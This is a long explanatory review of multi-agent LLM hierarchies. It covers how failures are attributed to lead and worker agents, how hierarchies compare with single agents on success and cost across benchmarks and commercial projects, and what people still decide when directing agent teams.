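Blame is harder to assign when the mistake and its effects are far apart. Suppose a lead agent plans to look up the boards of all companies in an index but uses last year's list. The workers report every board correctly and a final agent combines their reports without error, but the answer omits a company that joined the index in March. The error came from the lead's plan but becomes visible in the final answer.

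Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition for such cases. They call a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, and $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The corrected run $\tau^{(i,t)}$ keeps everything before step $t$, replaces the mistake with a correct action and adjusts the later steps accordingly. If several mistakes are decisive, the failure is attributed to the earliest, which in the example above is the lead's choice of list.

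In practice, the annotators imagined the corrected run instead of carrying it out, and choosing the earliest mistake tends to shift blame towards planning. A lead could have prevented many workers' mistakes with a more careful brief, so it matters what counts as a mistake. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more explicit rule. The instruction is to blame if it already contains the error and the worker carries it out, while the worker is to blame only if it departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own.

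In one case, a worker planning accommodation mistook a hotel's nightly price for the price of two nights. Later agents corrected the budget for food and activities but kept the hotel figure through several checks. The annotators blamed the accommodation worker, even though any of the later agents could have caught the mistake.

*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps. The decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs it came more than 100 steps before the end, so tracing a failure back from the wrong answer may require reading many steps.

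### Finding the agent and the step

Developers could skip this reading if a model could find the decisive mistake for them. To test whether models can, Zhang and colleagues assembled Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems. Magentic-One produced 58 of the failures, and the rest came from teams of agents that software assembled for each question. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour for each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

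GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole trace at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Newer models and methods do much better. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces it backwards through the messages that assign or hand over work and through any distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. The model then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline. This can help it connect a brief to the faulty report it led to, even if 50 steps of other agents' work separate them.

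| Failures | Judge | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole trace | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, method of Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash, method of Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| LongRCA | Two people labelling separately | 66.1% | 40.3% |

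The last row shows how often pairs of annotators agreed before experts settled the final labels. It suggests that part of the difficulty is in the question, though it isn't a strict upper limit for models. In 38% of pairs, the annotators chose steps more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes, and its dataset keeps each annotator's explanation instead of forcing a single answer.

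The 52.3% for long runs is also only 12 percentage points above the 40.3% you would get by always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task.

A better model alone doesn't reliably find the step where a failure began. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read whole Magentic-One traces at once, it found the exact step in 3.4% of cases, about as often as GPT-4o had. The set-up may explain part of this, since *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports 24.1% for a specialised model that also read the whole trace. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to keep searching long logs raised its score from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1, while allowing it to continue without that prompt barely helped.

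Guo and colleagues raised their own result to 31.0% by checking how each agent had used what it received. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Comparing the program's output with the next agent's message reveals the mistake, whereas tracing where the final answer came from would lead back to the program, whose output was correct.

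The same method found the exact step in 80.9% of Magentic-One failures from another dataset, Who&When Pro. But according to *ReCast* (2026), all 12,326 failures in that dataset come from successful runs into which researchers inserted an error. The runs are also much shorter. For Magentic-One runs with more than seven agent steps, accuracy fell to 56.1%. High scores on inserted errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work on natural failures in long runs.

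### How often the lead is at fault

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attributed 32.4% of the failures in four hierarchies to the workers and the rest to the lead agent. The systems wrote research reports, programmed, browsed the web and answered questions from documents. GPT-4o led all four, and the workers were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The lead's share was highest, at 79%, in answering questions from documents, where the lead often failed to reconcile workers' conflicting reports. Its share was lowest in web browsing, at about 64%, because workers ran into broken image links and unexpected page content.

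These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. People sorted the failures by hand, counting planning and routing errors against the lead and tool-use errors against the workers. A worker that runs the right search and then misreads the result fits neither category. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many failures were sorted, how many people sorted them or how often those people agreed. They also note that a lead often tries to compensate for a worker's mistake. If the lead then loses track of the task, the failure may look like the lead's.

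In Who&When, annotators blamed the worker that operates the browser for more of Magentic-One's 58 failures than any other agent, so they blamed the lead for fewer than half. Zhu and colleagues, however, attributed most failures in the programming system they tested to the lead, even though that system was also based on Magentic-One. The two studies used different tasks and different rules for assigning blame, so it isn't clear which explains the difference in results.

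A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues is better evidence that the choice of lead matters. They kept the same seven workers and changed only the lead. The success rate on 679 tasks ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They didn't vary the workers in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether a better lead helps more than better workers.

GPT-5 did badly as a lead, with a success rate of 11.7%. Reducing its reasoning effort raised the share of steps it got right from 25% to 30%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from its instructions and the workers' reports. If so, a model's results on problems it solves alone may be a poor predictor of how well it leads.

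### Faults introduced on purpose

When researchers introduce a fault deliberately, they know where it started. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result. They introduced one of five faults through the instructions, with 30 runs for each fault. A second version presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four departments.

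| Fault | Correct result, plain arithmetic | Correct result, loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains false information | 0% | 0% |
| Two earlier results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed visibly, the model did the calculation without it. When a tool returned a false number, the model used it because the number looked like any other. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed much the same pattern on the plain arithmetic. Opus recovered from conflicting results in 10% of runs, but it recovered from ambiguous instructions less often than Sonnet did.

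Retrying didn't help with the last three faults, because the cause was still there on the next attempt. Having a correct earlier value to compare with did help. In a further test covering the hidden faults, the model recovered in 67% of runs when it received such a value and was allowed to correct the error, compared with 8% when it had the same permission but no correct value. A reviewer without an independent source for a number may have much the same difficulty.

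Chen and colleagues also counted how many later stages each hidden fault corrupted. The average rose from 0.9 in a chain of three stages to 4.7 in a chain of seven. They point out that the test's design partly causes this, since each stage needs the number from the stage before it. A hierarchy in which workers search separately should spread errors less, until the lead combines their reports.

The test also used only one model, working through the stages in order. It shows how readily a model accepts bad input, but not how a lead and several workers would handle the same fault.

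### Comparing the counts

Averaging the percentages from these four studies would make no sense, because they measure failures differently. Suppose a lead puts the wrong year in a brief, the worker follows it, and a reviewer approves the result. Cemri and colleagues could record two failures, an ignored requirement and an incorrect check. Under the rules of *LongRCA Bench*, only the lead's mistake is decisive. Zhu and colleagues would probably also blame the lead, for a planning error. OrchestraBench can't show how often such a mistake happens, because its developers chose how many faults of each kind to introduce.

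MAST also has no failure type for agents that overwrite each other's files, a frequent problem in the commercial coding tools that Li and colleagues tested. Most of the Berkeley traces came from systems whose agents took turns, so this problem had little chance to appear.

The studies are more consistent on how failures develop. Agents often pass on mistakes they receive instead of correcting them, such as a misread birthplace, a wrong hotel price or a false number in a calculation. A plausible but wrong result can get through several more agents before anyone notices. ChatDev's repairs and its differences from MetaGPT also show that developers can change how often and in what way a system fails without changing the model.

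None of these studies repeats the Berkeley count with models from late 2026, so the current mix of failures is unknown. Some types have probably become rarer, because newer models drift less on their own and larger context windows should reduce lost history. Others have persisted. Cim and colleagues found that even recent models often keep working after reaching a correct solution, and Opus 4.8 still used false information from its context in every OrchestraBench run. If the more obvious failures continue to decline, plausible errors that nobody checks will make up a larger share of failures.

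## Performance and cost against a single agent

A hierarchy has to beat a single agent by enough to justify its cost. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its Research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. The figure is relative, so a score of 76 against the single agent's 40, for example, would be a gain of about 90%. Anthropic didn't publish either score or say how many questions the test contained.

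The hierarchy probably also used far more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic reports that, on average, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, a ratio of about 3.75 between the two. These averages cover many kinds of use, so the ratio on the research test may have been different. The difference in cost was presumably smaller, because the workers ran on a cheaper model.

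More tokens tend to improve results however the agents are organised. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

The 90.2% improvement combines the effects of the hierarchy and a larger token budget. The 80% figure can't separate them because it is a correlation. An agent that gives up early uses few tokens and also fails, but forcing it to continue might not help. Separating the effects would require testing a single agent with the same token budget as the hierarchy, and Anthropic didn't report such a test.

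### Six kinds of task

In a December 2025 study, which they later revised, Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents: a hierarchy with a lead and three workers, a flat team, a hybrid whose workers could also message each other, and independent agents whose outputs were joined in a final step. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks), for a total of 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers aimed for the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

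| Task | Single agent | Hierarchy | Change with hierarchy | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

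The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The study's headline range, from +80.8% to −70.0%, combines results from two arrangements of agents, and the worst result for a hierarchy was −50.3%. The hierarchy clearly helped on only one of the six tasks. Across all configurations, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and hierarchies 46.3%.

The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. To analyse a company, one worker could study news and regulation, another its official filings and a third the effect on its operations, and none had to wait for the others. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them. In the Minecraft task, an agent has to craft an item from materials it already holds. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The hierarchy gave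 one worker the recipe, one the inventory and one the crafting, although the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used much of their budget on messages to each other.

The browsing result seems to conflict with Anthropic's. One likely reason is that 4,800 tokens is a small fraction of a 200,000-token context window. The main argument for a hierarchy is that several windows hold more than one, which hardly applies to a task this small. The models also matter. When Kim and colleagues later ran three newer models on the browsing task, all three did better in a hierarchy. GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

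The budgets may not have been as equal as intended. Hierarchies took 27.7 turns on average and single agents took 7.2, and single agents had about 3.1 times as many successes per token. Since the two succeeded about equally often, this ratio implies that the hierarchies used roughly three times as many tokens. If so, the hierarchies did no better overall even with more tokens.

### The 45% threshold

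Kim and colleagues also estimate when extra agents stop helping. They fitted an equation to all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P_{\text{SA}}$$

Here $P_{\text{SA}}$ is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average. The expression reaches zero when $P_{\text{SA}}$ is 0.170, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that adding agents will lower the score.

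It makes sense that a hierarchy helps stronger agents less, because an agent that already succeeds has less room to improve while the coordination overhead stays the same. On the software issues, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 5% alone to 35% in a hierarchy, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70% to 50%. Each score comes from only 20 issues, so the true values could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

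The exact threshold is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, a range wide enough to move the threshold a long way in either direction. The other number, −0.236, is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after that adjustment is a different one. It shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, as expected.

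They also report that the threshold fitted 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It is a less reliable guide for hierarchies. On the command-line tasks, single agents averaged 34.4%, well below the threshold, yet the hierarchy still performed worse. A developer could reasonably treat a high single-agent score as a reason not to add workers, but a low score doesn't show that workers will help.

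### What the error figures measure

According to the same study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and hierarchies only 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues define this trace-level amplification as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, so the first figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. They estimate it from the tokens in the traces, with a single agent set at 1.

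For wrong answers they have a separate measure:

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{MAS}}}{E_{\text{SAS}}}$$

$E_{\text{MAS}}$ is the share of tasks that a system of several agents fails, and $E_{\text{SAS}}$ is the share that a single agent fails. The study puts the ratio $E_{\text{MAS}}/E_{\text{SAS}}$ at about 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates imply 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for hierarchies. Neither measure gives the share of errors a lead agent catches, which the earlier formula for surviving errors requires.

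Other measurements in the study give better evidence that a lead catches mistakes. Agents sometimes fail to use something they have already established, such as a figure from an earlier step. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent, 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with a lead. The rate of contradictions was also lower with a lead, at 9.1%, than with independent agents, at 16.8%.

The fitted equation explained only 37.3% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. Kim and colleagues report that their equation still correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. For the three newer models, however, it always predicted that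 the hybrid would be best, and the hybrid never was.

The researchers also kept the prompts identical to make the comparison fair. A company would adapt them to each setup, as Anthropic did when it gave its lead agent instructions for writing briefs. With tuned prompts, a hierarchy might therefore do better than these results suggest, but so might a single agent.

### Equal budgets in 2026

Later studies controlled the budget more directly, and their results conflict. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) make the strongest case for a single agent. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Each question required several facts, one after another, and the agents couldn't search for them.

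In the design most like a hierarchy, a planner divided the question into parts, workers solved them in parallel and another agent combined the answers. With 1,000 thinking tokens, this design averaged 36.9% and a single agent averaged 41.8%. With 10,000, the scores were 39.9% and 42.6%. The single agent scored lower only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. It also often used less of its token allowance, so its higher scores don't depend on using more tokens.

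Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context window, and $M$ the messages that agents would write on the basis of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an agent that makes perfect use of $C$ can always do at least as well as one that sees only $M$.

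The argument is valid, but hierarchies often fall outside its assumptions. If five workers search the web, they read pages that a single agent would never have opened, and their reports contain information that isn't in its context. The argument also assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. To test what happens when it doesn't, Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the context. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a team working in sequence beat the single agent, but the single agent still did better when they only added irrelevant sentences.

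Very long inputs may have a similar effect. In *SwarmBench*, one task consists of questions about collections of more than 24 documents, averaging over 200,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16.1% on this task when working alone and 40.4% as the lead of a hierarchy. It also did better as a lead on five of the other seven tasks, but worse at downloading the right set of files and at finding the cause of a software failure. The comparison didn't equalise budgets, and the workers could run on other models, so either factor may explain part of the gain.

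Two studies from October 2026 found gains from hierarchies beyond what their extra tokens explained. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the best single agent averaged 39.2 over eight benchmarks. When it revised its answer three times, it used nearly as many tokens as the hierarchy and scored 42.4. The hierarchy scored 51.5, so the extra tokens accounted for only about a quarter of the difference. But the hierarchy's lead agent had been trained specifically for its role, and revising an answer without new feedback is a poor way to use more tokens.

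*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) shows how poorly a single agent can use extra model calls. On data-analysis tasks, the researchers required a single GPT-5.5 agent to look at the data before answering and rejected every answer until it had made as many model calls as the hierarchy. The agent ran only one action on average, then repeated an answer after each rejection until the budget ran out. In 50% to 86% of runs, the repeated answer was the one it had given before looking at the data. The hierarchy therefore did better here because it got the model to investigate. Better instructions might have made a single agent investigate too, but the study's two single-agent versions can't show whether they would have.

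The better arrangement can also depend on the token budget. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* compared a lead agent with a single agent at proving that programs met their specifications. On the hardest set of problems, the lead solved more up to about 120,000 tokens per problem, and the single agent solved more beyond that. A lead can quickly start a new worker on a different kind of proof, which helps when the first idea is wrong. But when the idea is right and needs many small corrections, each decision by the lead may interrupt progress. In the longest runs with GPT-5.4, the single agent solved more problems in every set.

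### When a gain is worth paying for

A difference in success rates doesn't settle whether to use a hierarchy, because the more successful system may cost too much. If a correct result is worth $V$ and a wrong one is worth nothing, the hierarchy pays for itself when

$$V(P_H - P_S) > C_H - C_S$$

$P_H$ and $P_S$ are the success rates of the hierarchy and the single agent, and $C_H$ and $C_S$ are their costs per attempt. On Kim and colleagues' financial questions, the hierarchy's success rate was 28 percentage points higher. If it cost an extra $3 per question, it would be worth using when a correct answer is worth more than about $11.

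The same extra $3 is much harder to justify when the gain is smaller. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner that directed one worker, on routine tasks in business software. With the more expensive of two models, the single agent succeeded 78.7% of the time at $1.22 per task, while the planner and worker succeeded 78.8% of the time and cost more. For a gain of 0.1 percentage points, spending an extra $3 per task would make sense only if each success were worth at least $3,000.

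The planner helped somewhat more with weaker models and on harder tasks. In one of the business systems, it did better than the single agent on 24 tasks, including 13 that the researchers had labelled hard, such as creating several linked records. The planner explored the system before any agent acted, and sometimes found details that a single agent missed. On tasks simple enough to carry out directly, planning only added cost.

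A hierarchy sometimes costs less than a single agent. In the robot tasks mentioned earlier, the lead and its workers cost less than half as much as the single agent. The choice of model can affect cost even more.

### What planners and workers cost

Cursor's SQLite experiment gives an unusually detailed breakdown of cost. With the redesigned system, all four model mixes eventually passed the full test suite, but their costs differed by a factor of almost eight. These are the totals that The Decoder gives from Cursor's chart:

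| Planners | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The GPT-5.5 run cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went to workers and about $1,200 to planners. In the run with Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5, workers cost $411 and planners about $930. Planner costs were similar, so nearly all of the saving came from the workers.

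Lin's explanation is that only a few decisions in a large task need the best available model, such as how to divide it and how the main parts should fit together. Once the planner has made these decisions and written detailed instructions, a cheaper model can follow them. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and over 90% in most, so using a cheaper model for the workers saves far more money than using one for the planner.

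Token totals in The Decoder's article suggest that the gap between the two worker bills came from both token use and model prices, though the article attributes it almost entirely to prices. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run used 2.6 billion. If workers used 90% of the tokens in both runs, GPT-5.5 workers cost about four times as much per token and used between five and six times as many tokens, which together account for the 23-fold difference. Nobody repeated the runs, so another GPT-5.5 run might have used far fewer tokens.

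The two runs with Composer workers show why a cheap planner can lead to an expensive run. The total cost is

$$C = p_P T_P + p_W T_W$$

where $p$ is the price per token and $T$ the number of tokens, for planners ($P$) and workers ($W$). Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that its planning bill was slightly smaller. Its workers, however, used several times as many tokens as those under Opus. By subtraction, they cost at least $1,300, compared with $411, which far outweighed the small saving on planning.

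Lin doesn't explain why the workers needed so many more tokens. Fable's instructions may have left them more to work out for themselves, or Fable may have planned a larger program. The finished database engine was about twice as long as the one from the Opus run. Fable's run also started faster, passing about two thirds of the test suite within an hour. With only one run of each, the difference could also be luck. A developer comparing planners has to compare the cost of the whole run.

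Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which cost $5,153 and $20,057. These may not have been single agents, because Lin describes the GPT-5.5 run as GPT-5.5 "alone" even though it had both planners and workers. If the Opus and Fable runs did too, switching to Composer workers cut the cost by about three quarters with Opus and by almost nine tenths with Fable. Cursor graded these two runs only informally, so they may not have produced equally good databases.

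Cheaper workers aren't a safe choice for every task. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the browsing task, putting the strong model in the worker role gave better results with all three companies' models:

| Company | Strong lead, weak workers | Weak lead, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |

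The differences are small for a test of 100 questions, but they are all in the same direction. In a search, the workers have to judge sources and decide where to look next, and a lead can't make those decisions in advance. Cursor's workers had precise instructions and a compiler to reject many of their mistakes. Composer 2.5 is also a strong programming model, so the gap between planner and worker was probably smaller than in Kim and colleagues' mixes.

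### Coding since 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic advised against using several agents for most programming. It said that coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Cognition gave much the same advice that week.

Anthropic now sells dynamic workflows for large coding jobs, and a Claude Code setting called Ultracode uses them heavily. With Ultracode on, Willison asked in one sentence for an extension that lets SQLite answer queries in the SPARQL language, and Claude Code worked on it for more than 12 hours without further instructions. The Bun translation cost about $165,000, according to The Decoder.

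Yan, of Cognition, reports that the largest corporate customers' use of Devin grew about eightfold in six months. Yan attributes the general growth in agent use partly to better models, which account for the limits of their context windows and are better at summarising what a colleague needs to know, but still advises against letting several agents write at once.

Direct comparisons support a narrower version of the 2025 advice. On ordinary software issues, all four of Kim and colleagues' arrangements did worse than a single agent, some slightly and some clearly. The earlier tests of parallel coding had mixed results. A lead with two workers roughly matched a single agent on clashing requests, while Geng and Neubig found gains from a hierarchy. A developer still has little reason to add workers for a change that one agent can finish comfortably.

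The large projects are weaker evidence that hierarchies outperform single agents than their size suggests, because nobody has published a properly graded attempt at the same job by a single agent. They do show that hierarchies can now complete programming work that few people would have given them in 2025, at least where tests or a detailed specification exist. Most deployed agents had much smaller jobs in late 2025, when a study cited by The Decoder found that 68% of agents in production took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A job of ten steps rarely has enough separate parts to be worth dividing.

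## What people still decide at the top

A person who runs several agents without a lead agent has to split the job, remember which agent is doing what, and carry findings from one to another. A lead agent can take over most of that, but a person still has to state the goal, settle questions that the instructions leave open, correct the process when it goes wrong, and accept or reject the result. The time these four tasks take largely determines how much more work one person can direct.

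### A one-person company with a lead

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, October 2026) describes working both with and without a lead. Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac apps. Until late summer, Groth ran several agents at once and was the only connection between them. When a customer reported a bug, Groth copied the report from the support agent's conversation into a new one for a coding agent, and tried to remember which agents were changing which code.

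In September, Groth gave each project a lead agent that writes no code. It starts a worker for each piece of work, collects the workers' questions and presents them to Groth in one place. Groth now also has an agent above these leads that sends new work to the right project, follows up on stalled work and writes a morning summary of what needs a decision.

From January to early September, the app Backdrop had 25 commits or fewer in every week but one, which had 144. In the first three weeks with a lead agent, running in OpenAI's Codex, it had between 65 and 92 a week. At the end of September, Groth moved the same setup to Claude Code and the new Opus 5.5 model, and weekly commits soon reached 1,516. Groth credits the model for the last jump. The counts exaggerate the change, because Groth used to work for a day or more before committing.

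Groth can't have examined all of this closely. In another app, Sensei, 662 proposed changes were merged in five days, about 132 a day, and spending five minutes on each would have taken 11 hours a day. Fresh agents do the reviewing instead. Even so, Groth is the bottleneck, according to Groth's summary of the post.

### Stating the goal

Cursor's browser project shows the problem with giving too little instruction at the start. The system ran for a week without intervention, so nobody corrected misunderstandings along the way. Lin compares instructing it to instructing an ordinary coding agent with far more time and computing power, which magnify every flaw in the instructions.

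The agents that spent their effort on rarely used web features had been told to implement the specifications and fix bugs, with no order of importance. Lin's team also assumed the browser would be reasonably fast but didn't write that down. The agents balanced speed against their other goals only after the team gave explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Agents told to build the browser from scratch still used some outside libraries, until the instructions for a later run listed which ones they must not use.

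A longer list of requirements doesn't fully solve this. Lin found that agents concentrate on the items in a list and give everything else lower priority. Prohibitions such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish the work. Some problems needed software as well as instructions. Agents didn't always notice when their code froze or used ever more memory, so Cursor added tools that managed each program's resources and let the system recover.

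After the SQLite experiment, Lin concluded that the scarce input was the right description of intent, both there and in future software engineering. Lin compares the hierarchy to a compiler, which also turns a description into working instructions through a series of steps. Unlike a compiler, however, planners and workers may change the meaning at any step.

The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because SQLite's developers had already written the description. A team designing a new database would have to write its own description, and would probably discover some of the requirements only by trying early versions.

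### Settling ambiguities

Even good instructions leave questions open. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops before finishing a job and why people interrupt it. Claude sorted the reasons, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
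| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People interrupted Claude far more often because they had information it lacked than because they had changed their minds, which was rarely the reason. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

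Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Knowing the subject let people delegate more with each prompt. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, while a novice's led to about five.

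In these interactive sessions, a person was available to answer questions. A lead can answer some of its workers' questions from the information it already has, but it has to pass the rest up the hierarchy or guess. In a dynamic workflow, the user can grant permissions during a run but can't answer questions.

People can also answer recurring questions once, in advance, instead of for every ticket. *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, from the security company Abnormal, describes a system that turns customers' bug reports into finished fixes. Nearly 40 employees have written 88 short files for it, which record where the important code is, which product decisions are settled and whom to ask about the rest. Somebody has to keep these files up to date.

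### Correcting the process

Before the Bun port began, Sumner decided to translate the whole program at once, because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and to keep the old structure so that the team could still maintain the program afterwards. Sumner then spent three hours working on translation rules with Claude, and drew on experience to choose eight common kinds of mistake for separate agents to look for.

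Sumner spent most of the next 11 days monitoring and adjusting about 50 workflows. Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Asking agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit the memory and processing power that the tests could use. The machine still crashed several times.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. That is roughly 750 working days in total, compared with 11 days for one person using agents. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the 11 days don't include fixing the 19 regressions or addressing the findings from 11 rounds of automated security review. Sumner doesn't give the total hours worked.

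Mike Krieger corrected the process more drastically. Anthropic reports that he ran the entire Python port, revised the rules and the workflow, and ran it again, keeping only the output of the third run. Few managers would ask human programmers to throw away two finished versions. Sumner could test the rules on three files by comparing different translations line by line. Krieger was redesigning the program, so he had nothing to compare line by line and needed a complete run to see whether the design worked.

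Anthropic says the port was done over a weekend, but also mentions four consecutive nights of automatic testing, so the weekend presumably covers only the translation. It doesn't say how many hours Krieger himself spent.

Anthropic advises people to spend most of their time on the rules and the trial, after which the agents mostly work through queues. Sumner's account only partly fits this advice, because it describes about three hours of discussion followed by monitoring for most of 11 days. Monitoring may take little effort per hour, but it still kept an expert engineer on the project.

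### Accepting the result

Nobody could carefully read a million new lines in 11 days. Sumner read many of them beside the original code and also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences and enforcing the rules. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands by hand. These checks were enough for Sumner to commit to the new version, but not yet to release it.

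People can take longer to approve a change than an agent takes to write it. In one of Abnormal's examples, a support engineer reported a fault at 08:48, and the system had researched it by 09:02. The system posted a plan at 12:29, and a coding agent carried it out in under eight minutes. One engineer approved the change at 12:40 and another at 13:34, and it merged a minute later. A faster coding agent would have brought the merge forward by less than eight minutes.

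Abnormal's agents have merged more than 360 changes since late April, with approvals from more than 160 engineers. Because so many people shared the job of accepting work, the total is weak evidence of how much one person can direct.

Approval can also become a formality. In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, a developer asks the company's coding agent to delete an unwanted experiment, glances at the change and approves it, expecting to discover any mistakes later. The task cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the developer's time. The agent was working without a hierarchy and the risk was low, so a glance may have been enough. But a count of approvals wouldn't show whether a person glanced at a change or reviewed it carefully.

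### How often people step in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the survey that The Decoder cited, gathered data between April and November 2025 from people who build agents, and focused on systems in use or in pilot projects. Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps they took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five.

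Developers often chose these limits deliberately. In interviews, teams said they restricted the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents planned unpredictably and long runs took too much time. Of 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The figures therefore reflect how much freedom developers allowed, and the agents might have managed longer runs. Pan and colleagues also recruited participants largely through their own professional networks, and warn against treating the results as fixed rates.

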